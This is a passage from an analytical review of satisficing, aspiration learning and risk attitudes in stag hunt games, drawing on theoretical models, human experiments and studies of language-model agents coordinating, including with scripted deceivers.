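| 0.8 | 53 percent | 76 percent |

When 76 percent of the population ends up playing High, random partners choose different actions in more than a third of meetings, and the average payoff is about 3 instead of 5. Populations that start with few satisficers playing High can end up almost entirely playing Low. Dziubiński and Roy couldn't rule out cycles in the narrow zone where optimizers switch actions.

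### Why this is an easier problem than a stag hunt

High is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant in this game. With payoffs of 5 and 2, it is the better choice when the chance of meeting someone on High exceeds 2/7. The best-reply models with trembles would select High too, so the result doesn't show that satisficers can reach the payoff-dominant action when the other action is risk-dominant.

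Dziubiński and Roy also make the favourable assumption that the optimizers choose the action that gives them the higher payoff when all playing High and all playing Low would both be self-fulfilling. This can happen when the satisficers' behaviour doesn't determine which action is best, because the optimizers' choice then depends on what they expect of one another. When more than 5/7 of the population are optimizers, this assumption alone is enough to make them play High. If they instead expected one another to play Low, they would all do so, even if every satisficer played High.

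The payoffs matter even when there are no optimizers. In Dziubiński and Roy's game, a mismatch disappoints both partners equally, so mismatches make as many satisficers leave Low as leave High. In a stag hunt, a mismatch disappoints the stag hunter more. Suppose we apply the second equation to Game B, with an aspiration level of 3.5 and the function f from the simulations, which grows with the square of the shortfall. A hare hunter always falls short by 0.5, while a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter falls short by 3.5 and is 49 times as likely to switch. If everyone satisfices and at least a few hunt hare, the share hunting stag settles at 1 in 49, or about 2 percent.

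Optimizers who hunt stag would help, because satisficers would then meet fewer hare hunters. But they would have to make up about 98 percent of the population to keep the last satisficers moving to stag. They couldn't hold that share, since satisficers who hunt stag earn the same without the optimizers' cost. So the outcome in which satisficing displaces best replies and everyone plays efficiently doesn't carry over to Game B. A similar calculation shows that in Games A and C, too, a population of satisficers with a fixed aspiration level can't keep hunting only stag once a few agents hunt hare.

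### Optimizers that avoid risk

An optimizer can also differ from its partner in how averse it is to risk. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of agents that differ in this way. The agents have no aspiration levels. They favour actions with higher values but choose with some randomness, and they discount actions that could turn out badly if the partner behaves unexpectedly.

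The agents move around a 9-by-9 grid, collect resources and then meet to play a stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hare always pays 2. An ordinary optimizer prefers stag when its partner is more than 50 percent likely to choose it. Neither equilibrium is therefore strictly risk-dominant, although the paper calls hare risk-dominant.

In the paper's main example, the risk measure assigns an uncertain payoff u the value −(1/r) ln E[e^(−ru)], where E is the average over what the partner might do and r is the degree of risk aversion. With these payoffs, the threshold for choosing stag becomes 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), which is close to 50 percent when r is near zero and 88 percent when r is 1. Risk aversion therefore has much the same effect as making stag a riskier choice.

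The training results are consistent with this. The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag together and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hare and earned about 20. Agents trained without risk aversion also learned to hunt stag, and their returns fell between these two.

Gonzales and colleagues then disturbed one partner in each pair by making it, with some probability at each step, ignore its training and take a fixed action, such as always moving in the same direction. They ran 200 tests at each level of disturbance and measured how much of their original return the pairs kept. Risk-averse pairs that hunted hare kept most of their return at every level, while the returns of pairs that hunted stag fell sharply.

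This measure favours pairs that earned less to begin with. A pair that earns 60 on stag would have to lose more than two thirds of its return to do worse than a pair that earns 20 on hare and loses nothing. A designer who cares about total return could still prefer the fragile stag pair, unless disturbances are frequent or a low return is especially harmful.

Risk aversion was more clearly useful in *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup together. It hardly reduced what agents earned with their usual partners. When the partner was disturbed 30 percent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return, while agents trained with less risk aversion or none kept less than 40 percent. Playing safe apparently requires giving up little in *Overcooked*, unlike in the stag hunt, where it means settling for the worse equilibrium.

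### Reference points and aspiration levels

In prospect theory, the account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people also judge payoffs against a personal standard, called a reference point. They experience payoffs above it as gains and payoffs below it as losses, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In the standard version, a gain of z is worth z^0.88, and a loss of z is worth −2.25z^0.88. People also overweight small probabilities.

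A reference point can follow past payoffs just as an aspiration level does, but it affects behaviour differently. In Game B, an agent that applies these values to its payoffs without distorting probabilities treats hare as neither a gain nor a loss if its reference point is 3, and stag as either a gain of 1 or a loss of 3. It hunts stag only if its partner is more than 86 percent likely to do so. If its reference point is 4, hare is a certain loss of 1, and the threshold for hunting stag falls to 70 percent.

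An agent with a reference point of 4 uses it to compare its two actions, so if it expects its partner to hunt hare, it will still hunt hare, because hunting stag would bring a larger loss. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 4 uses that level to decide whether to keep its current action, so it will sooner or later switch away from hare, whatever its partner is likely to do.

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, paired agents of this sort with ordinary learners to model people interacting with AI systems, without using human participants. In their stag hunt, hunting stag pays 3 if both players do it and 0 if only one does, while hunting hare pays 2 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter. Stag is again the better choice when the chance that the other player hunts stag is above 50 percent.

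They used three types of agent:

- The standard learner uses Q-learning, with one estimate for each of its own actions.
- The prospect learner keeps an estimate for each combination of its own and its partner's action, along with a belief about what the partner will do. It then applies prospect theory to these estimates.
- The informed agent knows the payoff table and assumes that its partner will respond in the partner's own best interest to whatever it chooses. In a stag hunt, it therefore always hunts stag.

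The prospect learner based its reference point on its own past payoffs, its partner's past payoffs or its learned estimates. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and Waldner and colleagues looked at behaviour in the last 5,000.

When agents had no memory of previous rounds, two standard learners always settled on hare. Most other pairings settled on stag, including every pairing with an informed agent. The exceptions occurred when the reference point followed the learned estimates. A prospect learner and a standard learner then settled on hare, while two prospect learners chose each action about half the time. When agents could base their choices on the last two rounds, most pairings again settled on stag, but two standard learners chose each action about half the time.

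What the agents remember is a more likely explanation for their coordination than human-like attitudes to loss. Even in the pairing where prospect theory mattered most, it changed only about 0.4 percent of choices in the stag hunt. When a standard learner hunts stag alone, its estimate for stag falls, much as in the models where players keep a separate score for each action. A prospect learner records the failure under "stag while the partner hunts hare", so its estimate for hunting stag together doesn't change. Testing a learner with this kind of memory but without prospect theory would separate the two explanations, but Waldner and colleagues didn't do this.

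The informed agent succeeds for a simpler reason. It never stops hunting stag, so a learner that compares the payoffs of its own actions eventually finds that stag's is higher. Such a partner would help a satisficer less if the satisficer hunts hare and aspires to 3, because its payoff would fall short of that and prompt it to try stag only in Game A.

### AI agents designed around aspirations

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have proposed AI agents that pursue an aspiration instead of maximizing a reward. Such an agent plans ahead so that its expected total reward over a whole task falls within a target range. It can change course without first receiving a disappointing payoff, so results about satisficers that learn by trial and error don't directly apply to it.

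The level of the target would still matter in a stag hunt. In Game B, an agent with a target of 3 per round can meet it by hunting hare, whatever its partner does. With a target of 3.5, it must share a stag in some rounds to succeed, so its plan depends on what it assumes about its partner.

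## What people do in stag hunt experiments

People who play a stag hunt repeatedly with changing partners often begin by hunting stag, but many groups later move to hare. How many people stay with stag depends on how confident they need to be that their partners will hunt stag, and on how much more a shared stag pays than a shared hare. Best-reply models leave out the second factor. It is harder to establish whether satisficing explains this behavior, because other learning rules often predict the same choices.

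### The cost of a wrong choice

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three stag hunts in which stag is the better choice only if a partner is more than 80 percent likely to choose it. The best replies are therefore the same in all three games, but the loss from a wrong choice differs. Suppose the payoffs are rescaled so that a shared stag pays 4 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. If 60 percent of partners hunt stag, a player who also hunts stag earns less on average than by hunting hare, by 0.89 in the first game, 0.44 in the second and 0.27 in the third.

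| | High cost | Medium cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare against stag | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| Hare against hare | 3.56 | 1.78 | 1.07 |
| Share hunting stag in round 1 | 53 percent | 70 percent | 75 percent |
| Share hunting stag in round 8 | 31 percent | 55 percent | 71 percent |
| Lowest and highest group in round 8 | 0 and 75 percent | 13 and 88 percent | 38 and 100 percent |

Each game had 64 players, split into groups of eight, who played with a random member of their group in each of 75 rounds. The shares come from data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled. The last column also includes 64 people who played the same game in a later experiment by Dubois and colleagues.

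On average, fewer than 80 percent of players hunted stag at the start, so best replies would lead a typical group to hunt hare in all three games. The share hunting stag fell in each game, but it fell least in the game where players lost the least by hunting stag.

Binmore and Samuelson's satisficers, who meet at random and copy one another, would produce the same order. Both actions earn 3.2 at the threshold in all three games. With that payoff held constant, their model favours stag more as the payoff for both hunting hare falls. But players who make best replies with errors would also produce this order if they made errors more often when the resulting loss was smaller.

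The results for fixed pairs suggest the opposite. A partner's switch to stag lowers a hare hunter's payoff only in the high-cost game, as it does in Game A, yet people hunted stag least often in that game. This is hardly evidence against Bendor and colleagues, because their players keep the same partner and can lead each other away from hare.

### How confident people need to be

Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data cover 970 people in eight experiments, none of which allowed communication or kept the same pairs together throughout. Three of the experiments included games equivalent to Game B, with 110 players in all. Of these players, 60 percent hunted stag in round 1 and 56 percent in round 8. But the groups differed widely, and by round 8 some hunted only stag and others only hare.

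Because stag was risk-dominant in only two of the pooled games, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range of games. In each of 15 rounds, people saw 16 stag hunts on one screen and chose an action in each. They never had the same partner twice. Each player always received 90 if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare, while the other two payoffs varied. The next table shows how the 70 people paid in the ordinary way played six of the games.

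| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Size of stag's basin | Hunting stag in round 1 | Hunting stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40 percent | 9 percent |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59 percent | 40 percent |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63 percent | 57 percent |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84 percent | 97 percent |

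People hunted stag more often when its basin was larger, meaning that stag was still the best choice when the risk of meeting a hare hunter was higher. This relationship grew stronger with experience. The effect was large in games where stag is risk-dominant (a basin above one half) and small in the others.

The second row is an exception to the general trend. Half the players in that game still chose stag in the last round, more than in the next two games, even though choosing stag required much more confidence that others would too. A lone stag hunter got 40 in that game and only 20 in the other two. A satisficer who switches more readily after a larger disappointment would also stay with stag longer when a failed attempt earns 40. Results also varied widely between sessions of the same game. In the fifth row, one session ended with more than 90 percent on stag and another with less than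 20 percent.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain these choices. Another 70 people played for a chance of winning $35, with each point adding one percentage point to that chance. Under standard theory, even a risk-averse person would then maximise expected points. By round 15, this group's choices did not differ significantly from those of the other players in any of the 16 games.

Playing many games at once did affect behaviour. When people played only the game in the third row, stag became more common with experience and reached high levels, although hare is risk-dominant. Complexity alone doesn't account for the difference, because people who played a single game with five actions behaved much like those who played a single game with two. Frydman and Nunnari (2025) also found an effect of context in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, where people coordinated more often when the experimenters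 drew payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variation in behaviour to imprecision in how people process the payoffs, which they call cognitive noise.

Repeated contact also seems to help people coordinate on stag. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, among the older experiments with a basin of 0.2, stag was more common where the same two people could expect to meet more often. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, a separate experiment, found that experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other equilibrium was risk-dominant. Their reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that errors favour risk dominance.

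### When only the size of the payoffs changes

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, discusses an experiment that comes close to testing whether people respond only to the difference in payoff between their options, as best-reply learners do, or also to how much they receive. In both of its games, stag pays 11 points more than hare against a stag hunter, and hare pays 13 points more than stag against a hare hunter. A player should therefore hunt stag in either game if the partner is more than 54 percent likely to do so. Silva's figures imply that a shared stag pays 1 point more than a shared hare in the first game and 71 points more in the second.

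In the first game, the share of people who hunted stag fell from 64 percent in round 1 to 50 percent in round 75. In the second, it rose from 81 to 88 percent. Best replies with errors can't explain this difference if people in both games have the same beliefs and their errors depend only on how much payoff they lose by making one, because that loss is the same in both games.

Satisficing could explain why the difference between the games grew. In the first game, a player loses almost nothing by accepting a shared hare. In the second, a shared hare is very disappointing to anyone who has shared a stag. But the games already differed by 17 percentage points in round 1, before anyone had received a payoff. People may have expected their partners to find the larger prize more attractive, or cared about what their partners earned. This initial difference could then have affected later play even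 without satisficing.

One proposed explanation splits the payoffs into three components: the average of all four payoffs, the gaps between a player's own options, and a "behavioral" component that measures how much a player gains on average when the partner hunts stag. Only the second component affects best replies. The behavioral component is

[(a + d) − (b + c)]/4,

where a is the payoff for a shared stag, b for a shared hare, c for stag alone and d for hare against stag. It equals 1 in the first game and 36 in the second.

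Silva disputes this explanation. In data from ten experiments with 33 different games, the behavioral component did not significantly predict choices, while the difference between the two equilibrium payoffs did. Silva proposes a measure called relative salience, which compares the appeal of stag's payoff with the appeal of hare's safety:

σ = [e/(e + e^α)] / [e^α/(e^α + e^(1−β))].

Here α is the payoff for hunting hare when the other player also hunts hare, and β is the payoff for hunting hare when the other player hunts stag, after rescaling so that a lone stag hunter gets 0 and players who both hunt stag get 1 each. People should be more likely to hunt stag when σ is above 1. σ is 0.97 for the first game and 1.38 for the second, which fits the direction of the results. For Games A, B and C, σ is 1, 0.90 and 0.86.

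Silva reports that this measure predicts choices better than risk dominance and two other measures based on payoffs. This result supports the view that people care about the size of the stag payoff, but the measure doesn't describe how they react to a particular success or failure.

### How people depart from best replies

If people make best replies with errors, the pattern of those errors can determine which equilibrium survives. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied this pattern in a coordination game that is not a stag hunt. Twenty people formed two groups that preferred different actions, and each person earned more when more of the others chose the same action. After each of 200 rounds, players saw their own payoff and how many people had chosen each action.

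Across 240 players, more than 92 percent of choices were best replies to the previous round. Deviations seemed to depend on players' preferences and their own previous choices, unlike independent trembles. When the best reply was the action the first group preferred, members of the second group deviated 18 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the treatment, compared with 1 to 7 percent for the first group. Players deviated about half the time if they had just deviated, but only 3 to 4 percent of the time if they had just made a best reply. In exit surveys, some players said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome.

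These persistent deviations helped whole populations move from one equilibrium's basin of attraction to another's, which happened at least five times in every session. Best-reply learners who err rarely and independently would take far longer to leave an equilibrium. People in this experiment erred more often, and those who wanted a different outcome tended to deviate repeatedly to bring it about.

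Lim and Neary also found that the chance of a deviation depended on how much the best reply paid, but not on how much the deviation would pay. Satisficers also decide whether to switch without considering the alternative's payoff, but the deliberate protests make it hard to treat this result as evidence of satisficing.

In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) found that people deviated from their best reply less often when they lost more by doing so. They arranged 20 people in a circle and linked each to four others. Players earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing the colour assigned to them. Over 150 rounds, 96 percent of choices were best replies. The formula fitted to these choices implies that people deviated about 18 percent of the time when they lost one unit by doing so and about 1 percent when they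 lost three.

Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax used a similar network game in 2016 to study whether people's errors depend on how much payoff they lose by making them. Lim and Neary consider that design less suited to detecting this, because half of its treatments had only six possible payoffs, while every treatment in their own experiment had 80. The disagreement is unresolved. Even if people do avoid errors that lose them more, that alone would not help them leave hare in Games A, B and C, where a player who deviates alone loses more from both-hare than from both-stag.

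The high share of best replies is also weaker evidence against satisficing than it looks, because once a group has settled on an equilibrium, best-reply learners and satisfied satisficers both repeat their actions. The two rules can coincide while play is changing, too. In one version of Mäs and Helbing's game, a player with two neighbours on each colour earned 3 units, including a bonus of 1. If one of the two matching neighbours switched colour, the player's payoff fell to 2 and changing colour became the best reply. The same drop would have left a satisficer with an aspiration level of 3 dissatisfied.

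### People who see only their own payoffs

In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) studied people who didn't know what game they were playing or what others had done. The 236 participants played a public goods game, not a stag hunt.

In each round, players had 40 coins and could put any number of them into a "black box". Players were told that a mathematical function with a random component would convert these coins into a return. In reality, the computer formed new groups of four every round, and each coin contributed gave every member of the group 0.4 coins in one version and 1.6 in the other. Whatever the others did, a player therefore earned the most by keeping everything in the first version and contributing everything in the second.

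The next table shows behaviour among people who started with the black box, before they had seen the rules.

| | After a fall in payoff | After a steady or higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same contribution again | 23 percent | 33 percent |
| Average change among those who changed | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
| Returned to the old contribution after trying a new one | 21 percent | 8 percent |

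People searched more often and more widely after their payoff fell, as win-stay, lose-shift suggests. But two thirds changed their contribution even when their payoff had held steady or risen since the previous round, so "win-stay" describes them poorly. Some of them may still have been below their aspiration level, which the experiment did not measure. For example, someone whose payoff rose from 30 to 35 coins may have hoped for 45.

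Nax and colleagues also looked at people who had made the same contribution twice but saw their payoff change because others had acted differently. These people were 13 percentage points more likely to change their contribution after a fall in payoff than after a rise. In the models, a similar reaction leads hare hunters to switch to stag in Game A.

People reacted similarly when they knew the rules and saw the contributions in their group, so lack of information was not the only reason for these reactions. Some still didn't contribute everything when each coin returned 1.6, although contributing everything was always the best choice. People seem to respond to their own past payoffs even when they could calculate a best reply. But each version of this game has only one equilibrium, so it can't show whether such people would switch from hare to stag.

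### Telling the rules apart

*Learning in network games* (2018) used games in which players want to choose differently from one another, partly because different learning rules more often predict the same choice in pure coordination games. The final outcome of a stag hunt is an especially poor guide to how players make their choices, because a group may end up choosing hare whether its members make best replies, doubt one another, or find that hare meets their aspirations.

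The low-cost game of Battalio and colleagues allows a sharper comparison from one round to the next. Hare pays 3.73 against stag but only 1.07 against hare. The table compares a satisficer who aspires to 2 with a player who best-replies to beliefs based on recent partners' choices.

| What the player has just experienced | Satisficer's response | Belief-based player's response |
|---|---|---|
| Hunted hare and met a stag hunter | Stays with hare | Becomes more inclined to hunt stag |
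| Hunted hare and met another hare hunter | Becomes likely to try stag | Becomes less inclined to hunt stag |
| Hunted stag and met a hare hunter | Becomes likely to switch to hare | Becomes more inclined to hunt hare |

The first two rows distinguish the rules because the player's payoff and what the player learns about partners favor different choices. In Game A they favor the same choice, because a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets a disappointing payoff and also has reason to expect more stag hunting. The third row can't distinguish the rules in any stag hunt, so the common observation that people give up stag after hunting it alone is not good evidence of satisficing.

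## Groups of language models in stag hunts

Language models often hunt stag together from the first round of a game. Satisficing can't explain that first choice, because a satisficer reacts to payoffs and the models haven't received any yet. In other experiments the models mostly hunt hare, and the difference often comes from the messages they exchange or the wording of their instructions. No published experiment appears to have given language models an aspiration level in a stag hunt, so it is unknown whether they satisfice in later rounds.

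### How demanding the games are

The games in these experiments require very different degrees of confidence in the other players. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four players get 10 points each if they all hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0. Hare always pays 3. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten players get 20 each if they all hunt stag. A failed stag hunt pays 0, and hare always pays 12. In the main game of *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), a stag hunt needs only three of the five players.

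Suppose each partner independently hunts stag with probability p. In the four-player game, all three partners do so with probability p³, so stag earns 10p³ on average and beats hare when p is above about 0.67. With ten players, stag earns 20p⁹ on average, which exceeds 12 only when p is above about 0.94.

| Game | Successful stag hunt pays | Hare pays | Stag is better if the hunt succeeds with a chance above | Stag is better if each partner hunts stag with a probability above |
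|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game B | 4 | 3 | 75 percent | 0.75 |
| Four players, all needed | 10 | 3 | 30 percent | 0.67 |
| Five players, three needed | 4 | 2 | 50 percent | 0.39 |
| Ten players, all needed | 20 | 12 | 60 percent | 0.94 |

The last column probably overstates the difficulty for copies of one model that receive the same instructions, since they are likely to make similar choices. If an agent's nine partners always made the same choice as one another, the agent would need to be only 60 percent sure that they would hunt stag.

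### One word before each round

Madmoun and Lahlou tested four models released in 2024: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The agents knew the name of the game, the payoffs and everyone's past actions. Each trial lasted three rounds, although the agents were told there would be ten. In groups with one agent of each model, the cooperation rate was 0 percent without communication and 96.7 percent when each agent could first send the group a single non-binding word.

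Without messages, groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, did better, cooperating 52.2 percent of the time. Their average payoff was 17.9 points, between the 9 points for three rounds of hare and the 30 for three successful hunts. With messages, they cooperated 100 percent of the time. The word "stag" made up 73 percent of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

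The instructions may have contributed to the failures. Madmoun and Lahlou described hare to the agents as the safe, low-risk outcome and asked them to analyse the risk that coordination would fail. The paper also reports the same pattern for three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, but those models played a public goods game. The game had four players and multiplied contributions by four, so each player got its own contribution back in full whatever the others did. Contributing therefore carried no risk like that of hunting stag, apart from the punishments that players could impose on one another afterwards.

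More recent models can coordinate without messages when they have only one partner. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against a copy of themselves, and told each agent that its partner was the same model. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. In the stag hunts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A habit of picking the first option can't explain these scores, because the researchers rotated the labels of the actions.

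Larger groups were harder for the models. Sinishaw and colleagues also gave the 11 smaller models a game in which two teams, with four to six agents in all, earn a reward only if enough members of each team choose the right action. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.59 with two actions and fell to between −0.02 and 0.24 with three. The researchers left GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash out of this part because of the cost of running them, so it isn't known how the strongest models in the study would have done in teams.

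### False signals

A one-word message helps only while agents have reason to believe it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) repeated the four-player game with messages, using the same four models in their main experiment. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds, and agents could see all past messages, actions and payoffs. With honest agents, 89 percent of choices were stag and the hunt succeeded in 77 percent of rounds. They then replaced one or two agents with a program that always sends the word "stag" and hunts hare.

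| Share of the other agents hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98 percent | 91 percent | 85 percent |
| One deceiver | 98 percent | 43 percent | 38 percent |
| Two deceivers | 100 percent | 23 percent | 33 percent |
| One deceiver that hunts hare half the time | 97 percent | 62 percent | 48 percent |

One constant deceiver makes a successful hunt impossible, so every stag hunter gets 0 points. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 32 of their trials, but Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. Since only hare earned points, Qwen and Llama must have kept hunting stag in about 85 percent of rounds.

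Mixtral and DeepSeek behaved as a satisficer would after a payoff of 0. But they could also see which agent had broken its word, and expecting it to do so again would also lead them to choose hare. One of Mixtral's written explanations cites this history. Neither account fits Qwen and Llama, because an agent with any aspiration level above 0 would have been dissatisfied with stag, and the record gave little reason to expect a successful hunt. After four failures, Qwen justified a fifth attempt by citing the cooperative language in the latest messages and the high payoff for success.

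These differences between models are only partly stable. Qwen kept hunting stag in most trials in every group El Mir and colleagues tried. GPT-4o, which they added in later groups, ended up hunting hare in all 27 of its four-player trials, including 12 in which it did so from the start. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently to hare in only 10 of 27 trials.

### Hidden messages and the wording of the instructions

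El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw the messages of two neighbours. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. No agent was programmed to deceive.

| Share of choices that were stag | Agents knew who could see what | Agents did not know |
|---|---|---|
| All messages visible | 82 percent | 100 percent |
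| Ring | 35 percent | 100 percent |
| Star | 24 percent | 88 percent |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing messages did little harm in themselves, and that agents stopped hunting stag because they worried about players they couldn't see. The ring results support the first claim, since agents that unknowingly missed a message all hunted stag. The second claim is less certain, because the agents that knew about the restrictions were also prompted to consider what unseen players might have said and then asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could make an agent cautious. The other agents weren't asked this, and their instructions also left out the number of players. The first row shows that such differences matter, because agents in both columns saw every message, yet the share hunting stag differed by 18 percentage points.

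### When a program reverses the agents' choices

Liu and colleagues corrupted agents' actions in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, in games of up to four rounds. Agents chose in turn and could read the reports of those before them. For some agents, a program replaced stag with hare or hare with stag, both in the public record and in the calculation of payoffs. The other agents didn't know this could happen.

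In the game where three of five agents must hunt stag, the hunt succeeded 97 percent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12 percent of the time with four. Most of this drop follows directly from reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag, the hunt still succeeds when two choices are reversed but fails when three are. With four corrupted agents, the agents' original choices would have produced a successful hunt 78 percent of the time.

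The uncorrupted agents were therefore slow to abandon stag, even though it had become a poor choice. With four corrupted agents, they earned 1.44 on average, while hare would have given them 2 every time. A satisficer that aspired to 2 would have been dissatisfied with most of these hunts but would have had at most three chances to react. The researchers had also told the agents that their goal was to help the group reach the best equilibrium, so the agents may have kept choosing stag only because they were following this instruction.

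Liu and colleagues compared 2,852 choices with the predictions of rules based on public reports. Under these rules, an agent uses the reports to estimate how likely others are to choose stag, and hunts stag if the estimate is above the payoff threshold. Depending on the rule, the predictions matched 83 to 85 percent of choices. The best match was 96 percent for GPT-5.2 but only 62 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest rule uses only the current round's reports, which a satisficer would ignore. This suggests that the models reason about their partners rather than satisfice, but the evidence is weak. The study didn't test a satisficing rule on the same choices, and quite different rules can all reach a high match when most agents hunt stag most of the time.

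### Ten copies that can watch one another

Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, play 20 rounds without exchanging messages. After each round, every agent learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. The researchers varied the number of one-way links between agents from 0 to 90, with each link letting one agent see another's past actions, and ran every setting 12 times. They required all ten agents to choose stag for a hunt to succeed because the model coordinated too easily under weaker requirements.

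The study reports total payoffs, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before, but not the share of agents hunting stag. A group that always hunted stag would score about 2,566, and one that always hunted hare about 1,540. The groups averaged 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90 links, but there was no significant trend as links increased. Weighting rounds the same way, these totals imply that the hunt succeeded in roughly 53 percent of rounds at least without links, and 85 percent at least with all of them.

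Some groups did much worse. In one setting, where there were few links and most came late in the game, groups averaged 1,247. Ten agents hunting only hare would have earned more, so some agents must have kept joining stag hunts that failed.

The links provide one piece of evidence against pure satisficing. An agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to hunt stag when all the agents it could see had hunted stag in the previous round than when they had all hunted hare, other things being equal. The choices of agents it couldn't see had almost no effect, even though any hare hunter ruins the hunt, seen or unseen. An agent that reacted only to its own payoffs would have no reason to respond differently to the agents it could see and those it couldn't.

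A small model did fairly well in the most demanding of these games, while four larger models failed in an easier one. This may be because identical copies coordinate more easily, as the results for pairs from the same family suggest. But Ilami and Heydari also told their agents that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, whereas Madmoun and Lahlou emphasised the risk. Nobody has yet tested both groups with the same instructions.

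### Why the aspiration theorems don't apply

Hare gives a constant payoff in the four-player and ten-player games, as it does in Game B, so a partner's switch to stag never gives a satisfied hare hunter a reason to change. The efficiency theorems of Chasparis and colleagues and of Pradelski and Young exclude such games. Whether a group of language models stays on hare or hunts stag in these games is therefore not evidence for or against those theorems.

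High initial aspirations could still lead satisficers to stag, as they do under the S-algorithm in Game B, but the experiments were too short for this to happen often. Four dissatisfied agents choosing at random all pick stag in one round out of 16 on average, so they have a 28 percent chance of doing so within five rounds. Ten such agents have a 2 percent chance within 20 rounds. Random search by dissatisfied agents therefore can't explain why El Mir and colleagues' honest agents chose stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, or why Ilami and Heydari's groups succeeded in more than half of all rounds.

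### Telling a model to avoid or seek risk

Adding one sentence to the prompt can move a model towards hare or stag. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, described 15 layouts of a small grid to Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The descriptions gave each hunter's distance to the stag and to the nearest hare, and the model had to name its target in one word. The instructions set the payoffs at 5 points for a shared stag and 1 for a hare. If distances are ignored, these payoffs make stag the better choice when the partner is more than 20 percent likely to join.

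Without further instructions, Llama was neutral or leaned towards stag, and Mixtral leaned towards hare. Adding the sentence "You are risk averse" made both choose hare more often, and telling them they were risk-seeking had the opposite effect. In one printed example, adding "You are risk averse" changed the answer for the same layout from stag to hare. In the experiment by Gonzales and colleagues, training agents to be risk-averse also led them to choose hare. Justus and Baber mention a ceiling effect, since a model that already chooses stag almost everywhere can hardly become more risk-seeking.

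The stability of the effect is largely untested. Justus and Baber set the models to always give their most probable answer, so repeating a question would have revealed little, and they didn't try other wordings of the instruction. Their index is the number of hare choices minus the number of stag choices, divided by 15. They call a model neutral if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, which means six to nine hare choices, so one different answer can change a model's category.

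The models also received no payoffs between these choices, so the experiment can't show whether a risk-seeking agent would keep hunting stag after several failures. In a further test, the two models moved around the grid step by step with a scripted partner. Justus and Baber found that the models' paths resembled those of human players, but didn't measure whether the prompted attitude changed over time.

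Other results suggest that such dispositions depend on the rest of the instructions. When El Mir and colleagues told agents in the ring that some messages were hidden, Llama hunted stag 67 percent of the time and Qwen 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for Mixtral and 8 percent for DeepSeek. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four models always hunted stag.

Advice from earlier games can also have a large effect. Madmoun and Lahlou had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, summarise the lessons of several short games, and gave these summaries to agents before a longer public goods game. These agents earned 154 tokens on average, while agents given bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251. Many of the summaries warned that cooperation fails in short games, and agents applied the warning to a game where cooperation could succeed.

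### What existing tests measure

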